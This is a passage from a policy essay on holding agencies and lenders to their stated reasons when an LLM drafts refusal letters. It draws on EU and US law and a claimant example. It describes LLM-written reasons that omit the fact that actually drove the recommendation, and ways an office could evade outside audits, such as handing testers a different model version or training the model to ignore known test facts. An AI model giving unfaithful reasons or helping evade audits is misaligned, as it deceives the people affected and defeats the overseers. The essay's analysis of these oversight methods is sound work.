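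In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on lenders' refusal notices, one about complex algorithms and one about sample forms. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the agency's view was that a lender could not use a model being too complex to explain as an excuse. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, though America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the agency described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The statute still requires lenders to give accurate reasons, even without the circulars' explicit warning.

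Bank supervisors have not replaced that warning with a binding rule. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework on banks' use of AI. The framework creates no enforceable requirements and leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

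Colorado is going further by requiring banks, from 1 January 2027, to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A similar rule for benefits would show Rosa the note about the missing form. But the note might be one of two hundred items, with no sign that it was the reason for the decision.

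EU law also requires companies to explain how they actually made an automated decision. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025 the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this information must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". Read strictly, this rules out explaining a decision with a surrogate model that only imitates the original system's results.

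The company does not have to hand over the algorithm. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)). This is slow and expensive, but somebody outside the company may then see the material behind the explanation. However, the right covers only automated decisions, so Rosa's office could argue that a person decided her claim and cite the signature.

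Fink and Finck (2022) ask in *Reasoned A(I)dministration* whether the EU institutions' duty to give reasons still works when they rely on AI. They conclude that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several things unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps.

The EU courts ask for the reasoning the institution followed, which is ambiguous when an official accepts a model's recommendation. It could mean what drove the model's output or why the official accepted it. An AI-written explanation can be clear enough to satisfy a court in either sense without accurately reflecting what drove the output. The final AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision. "Software recommended refusal and an officer agreed" might satisfy much of that right but would tell Rosa little.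 Lancos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, still finds the European rules fragmented.

### Records of how the text came about

A duty to state the actual grounds is hard to enforce without evidence of what they were, such as the saved ChatGPT exchanges in the humanities grants case or the deleted Chinook notes. For a letter drafted by an LLM, a useful record would include the prompt, the documents the LLM received, the model version, the output and every later edit, with names and times. The prompt may be the most revealing part. "Should we pay this claim?" and "Write reasons for refusing this claim" could produce the same letter, but the second prompt shows that someone had already decided to refuse it.

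Storing such records costs little, since a million of them at 100 kilobytes each would fit on an ordinary laptop. Protecting the personal data in them costs more. Officials may also discuss sensitive matters by phone if they expect a court to read their prompts.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists ten questions that the record of a decision should answer, such as who decided, on what material, under which rule, and where someone can challenge the result. A model's output belongs with the evidence, and the record must state separately who adopted it and under which rule. In Rosa's case, the recommendation would not count as the decision, and the officer would have to write down why he accepted it.

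Brandes also tested how much of this a program can check, using 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each version with a single defect. The basic format check rejected the 51 with a missing section and accepted the other 113. It even accepted a record whose answers were all blank. Stricter checks, which Brandes had written to catch these defects, caught all of them but passed a record that falsely reported a split vote as unanimous. No check that reads only the record can detect such a false statement, because a false record can look exactly like a true one. Someone has to compare the record with one that the decision-maker did not write, such as a log kept by another body.

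A required field can become a formality. Under EU law, online platforms must explain why they restrict content, and they submit these explanations to a public database. In a small sample of one record from each of 25 platforms, Brandes found 18 with no text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The example records that came with Brandes's format used identical text about challenging a decision in five unrelated fields. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records.

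Time-stamped records work best against post hoc rationales, because they show which reasons existed on the day of the decision. They can also expose a pretext if someone wrote the real instruction down. Rosa's record would show that the reviewer spent two minutes and made no edits, which suggests rubber-stamping. It would also show that the LLM's input included the note about her earlier claim. It would not show whether the note affected the decision, but it would preserve what a tester needs to find out.

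### Making agencies justify the tool

A court could ask an agency that relies on an LLM to defend its use of the LLM as well as the decision. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, proposes this for American agencies that use LLMs to write rules. The agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs, and why it considers them reliable. Courts already expect something similar when agencies base rules on mathematical models.

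This standard would have exposed the vague prompt in the humanities grants case. In Rosa's case, the office would have to show that it had tested how the LLM judges good cause. But an agency could attach the same impressive statement about its methods to every decision, which would be boilerplate about the tool instead of the applicant.

Ascher and Lewis also read the law as requiring officials to deliberate. A DOGE proposal that allowed 0.01 seconds of human review for each public comment would give officials almost no time to do so. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and leave open how it applies where people do much of the work themselves.

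In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the law professor Nicholas Caputo (2026) argues that agencies should keep a dossier on each AI system they use in an official action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If an update to the system in effect amended the rule the system applies, the agency would have to follow the procedures for changing a rule. Judges would defer less to the agency's expertise and instead check whether it had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

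One audit can cover many decisions, so it takes much less work than examining each letter. Caputo is right to care about this, because past accountability rules have made government slow and hard to follow. A recent revision of a US air-quality limit drew 700,000 comments and took three years to change one number. A reviewer who spent 0.01 seconds on each comment would finish in under two hours.

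It is hard to decide what counts as a big enough change. Suppose an update to the LLM in Rosa's office raises the refusal rate from 30% to 45% for people with an earlier refusal on file, but not for anyone else. If one claimant in ten has an earlier refusal, the overall rate rises only from 30% to 31.5%. An office that watches only the overall rate could honestly report that little had changed. An accuracy audit could also miss the problem with the letters, because a system can reach the right result most of the time and still misreport why.

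### Tests by an outside body

Counterfactual tests, which change one fact in a file and run it through the system again, can directly detect AI-written reasons that are unfaithful. An agency testing its own system can choose facts it expects won't expose a problem, so an outside body should choose them. In Rosa's case, the testers might delete the note from her file and run each version 30 times. If the LLM recommends refusal 26 times with the note and four times without it, they have found that the note affected the recommendation even though the letter didn't mention it.

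The testers could then take 400 files that contain a note of an earlier refusal. Suppose the LLM refused 180 of these claims but refuses only 120 once the testers delete the notes, and that the 60 changed decisions are far more than chance would produce. If only three of the 60 original letters mentioned the earlier refusal, the office has been giving incomplete reasons to nearly everyone it refused because of it. The office could reopen those 60 claims, including Rosa's.

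The runs cost little, but secure access to personal files and competent staff would cost far more. An office could evade the tests by giving the testers a different version of the model from the one it uses, or by training the model to ignore a published list of test facts. The testers need the right to check the version against the logs and to choose new facts without notice. They also need to know how often officers depart from the model's recommendation, because if officers nearly always accept it, testing the model is close to testing the whole office.

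A cheaper check is to compare the stated reason with the evidence and with similar cases. Caputo expects AI to let courts, legislators and the public examine large records at much lower cost. Software could look for other claimants who left work without complaining to their employer. If the office paid 35 out of 50 of them, that reason alone did not decide Rosa's claim. The office would have to explain the difference or admit that it had another reason, which would help hold it to the commitment that Schauer says comes with giving a reason.

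This check works on decisions by people as well as by AI, and could catch a pretext that no document reveals. But claims are rarely identical, so a mismatch justifies asking about the decision, though it isn't enough for a finding of pretext. The overseers could also become rubber stamps themselves if they accept the software's comparisons without reading them.

### Reviewing outcomes without the reasons

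In a statistical review, reviewers set aside the letters and examine who gets refused. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a policy that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, such as people of one race or sex, unless it meets a legitimate need that a less harmful policy could not reasonably meet. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) notes that in areas such as employment and housing, statistical evidence of exclusion can be enough to oblige the decision-maker to explain itself. The stated reasons then have to account for the pattern of refusals. This makes statistical review the best available check on officers who are sincerely mistaken about why they decide as they do.

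Federal credit law moved the other way in April 2026, when the CFPB decided to stop using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026)). Two organisations challenged the rule in federal court in October (Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026)). Disparate-impact claims are still possible for housing loans under another federal statute, and under some state laws (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026)). Massachusetts, for instance, reached a settlement with a student lender partly over AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants (Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*).

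Lenders therefore still have to state the factors they actually used, but the federal agency has given up a tool that could show when those factors do not explain who gets credit. The two rules are more useful together because a lender can accurately cite a factor that stands in for race. In November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can do so (PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026)).

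Proxies also make the review easy to weaken. Analysts have to allow for real differences between groups, but if they adjust for employment history when it is the proxy, the gap they were looking for may disappear. An office that chooses its own adjustments can therefore report every year that it found no gap, even if one exists.

Comparing refusal rates by sex and nationality would probably not help Rosa, because the LLM counted an earlier refusal against her. Reviewers would have to think of comparing people with and without a note of an earlier refusal, and would then find refusal rates of 45% with the note and 30% without it. Even that gap could arise because people with an earlier refusal tend to have weaker claims. It also would not prove that the note decided Rosa's case, whereas rerunning her file without the note could.

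### Checking whether officials think

Some of the standards above depend on officials deliberating, which is hard to observe. An auditor could check how long each officer kept a file open and how often they changed the draft. Rosa's officer would do badly on both measures. But once officers know about the audit, they can leave the file open without reading it and change a few words before signing.

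If Adam Samaha's defence of rubber-stamping is right, an audit of officials' thoughtfulness may punish an office that decides well. It may also push the office to spend money on looking thoughtful, even though a check on the quality of its decisions would tell the public more.

Planting errors is a better test because it measures whether officers catch mistakes. Suppose an auditor slips 50 plainly wrong drafts in among 1,000 real ones and removes them before the letters go out. An officer who catches only five is evidently not reading the files, unlike one who catches 45. The test takes up officers' time, and they may learn to recognize typical planted drafts. It also shows only whether they notice errors. Rosa's letter contained none, so even a careful officer might have signed it.

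In the most serious cases, such as when someone may lose a home, the office could require the official to write down a conclusion and the main grounds before seeing any AI draft. If there are 2,000 such decisions a year and each takes an extra hour, the office would need little more than one extra full-time official. The rule would prevent the official from simply adopting the LLM's reasons, and Liu's experiment with Chinese judges gives some reason to expect less biased decisions. But an office could undermine the rule by classifying few cases as serious. Officials might also consult another LLM first, and those who comply can still be mistaken about their own grounds.

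### Rules that need little explanation

The remaining measure is a fixed rule, which reduces the need for explanation. Suppose the law said that anyone whose employer cuts their hours by at least a third has good cause to leave. Rosa's hours fell by about two-thirds, so the office would have to pay her. A letter refusing someone whose hours fell from 35 to 30 would need only those two figures and the rule. The claimant could check the result herself, and neither the note about an earlier claim nor the officer's opinion of her should affect it.

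The other measures become simpler for such decisions. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender that refuses automatically because of one fact must disclose that fact, so there is no ranking of factors to dispute. Brandes thinks an ordinary log is enough when there was nothing to settle. The rule also solves most of the boilerplate problem.

The rule disadvantages people whose circumstances it fits badly. Someone who loses a quarter of her hours and can no longer afford childcare may have an excellent reason to leave, but that reason would not count under the rule. Legislators could add a hardship exception, but officials would then have to judge hardship and give reasons for their judgment.

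Hidden grounds can also affect other parts of the process. An officer who cannot refuse Rosa under the rule can still doubt her payslips, or refer her for a fraud investigation because of the old note. If only some claimants get that scrutiny, the office needs to explain how it selects them. If an agency chose the one-third figure, it must also give reasons for the rule itself, and those could be as contrived as the reasons given for the census question.
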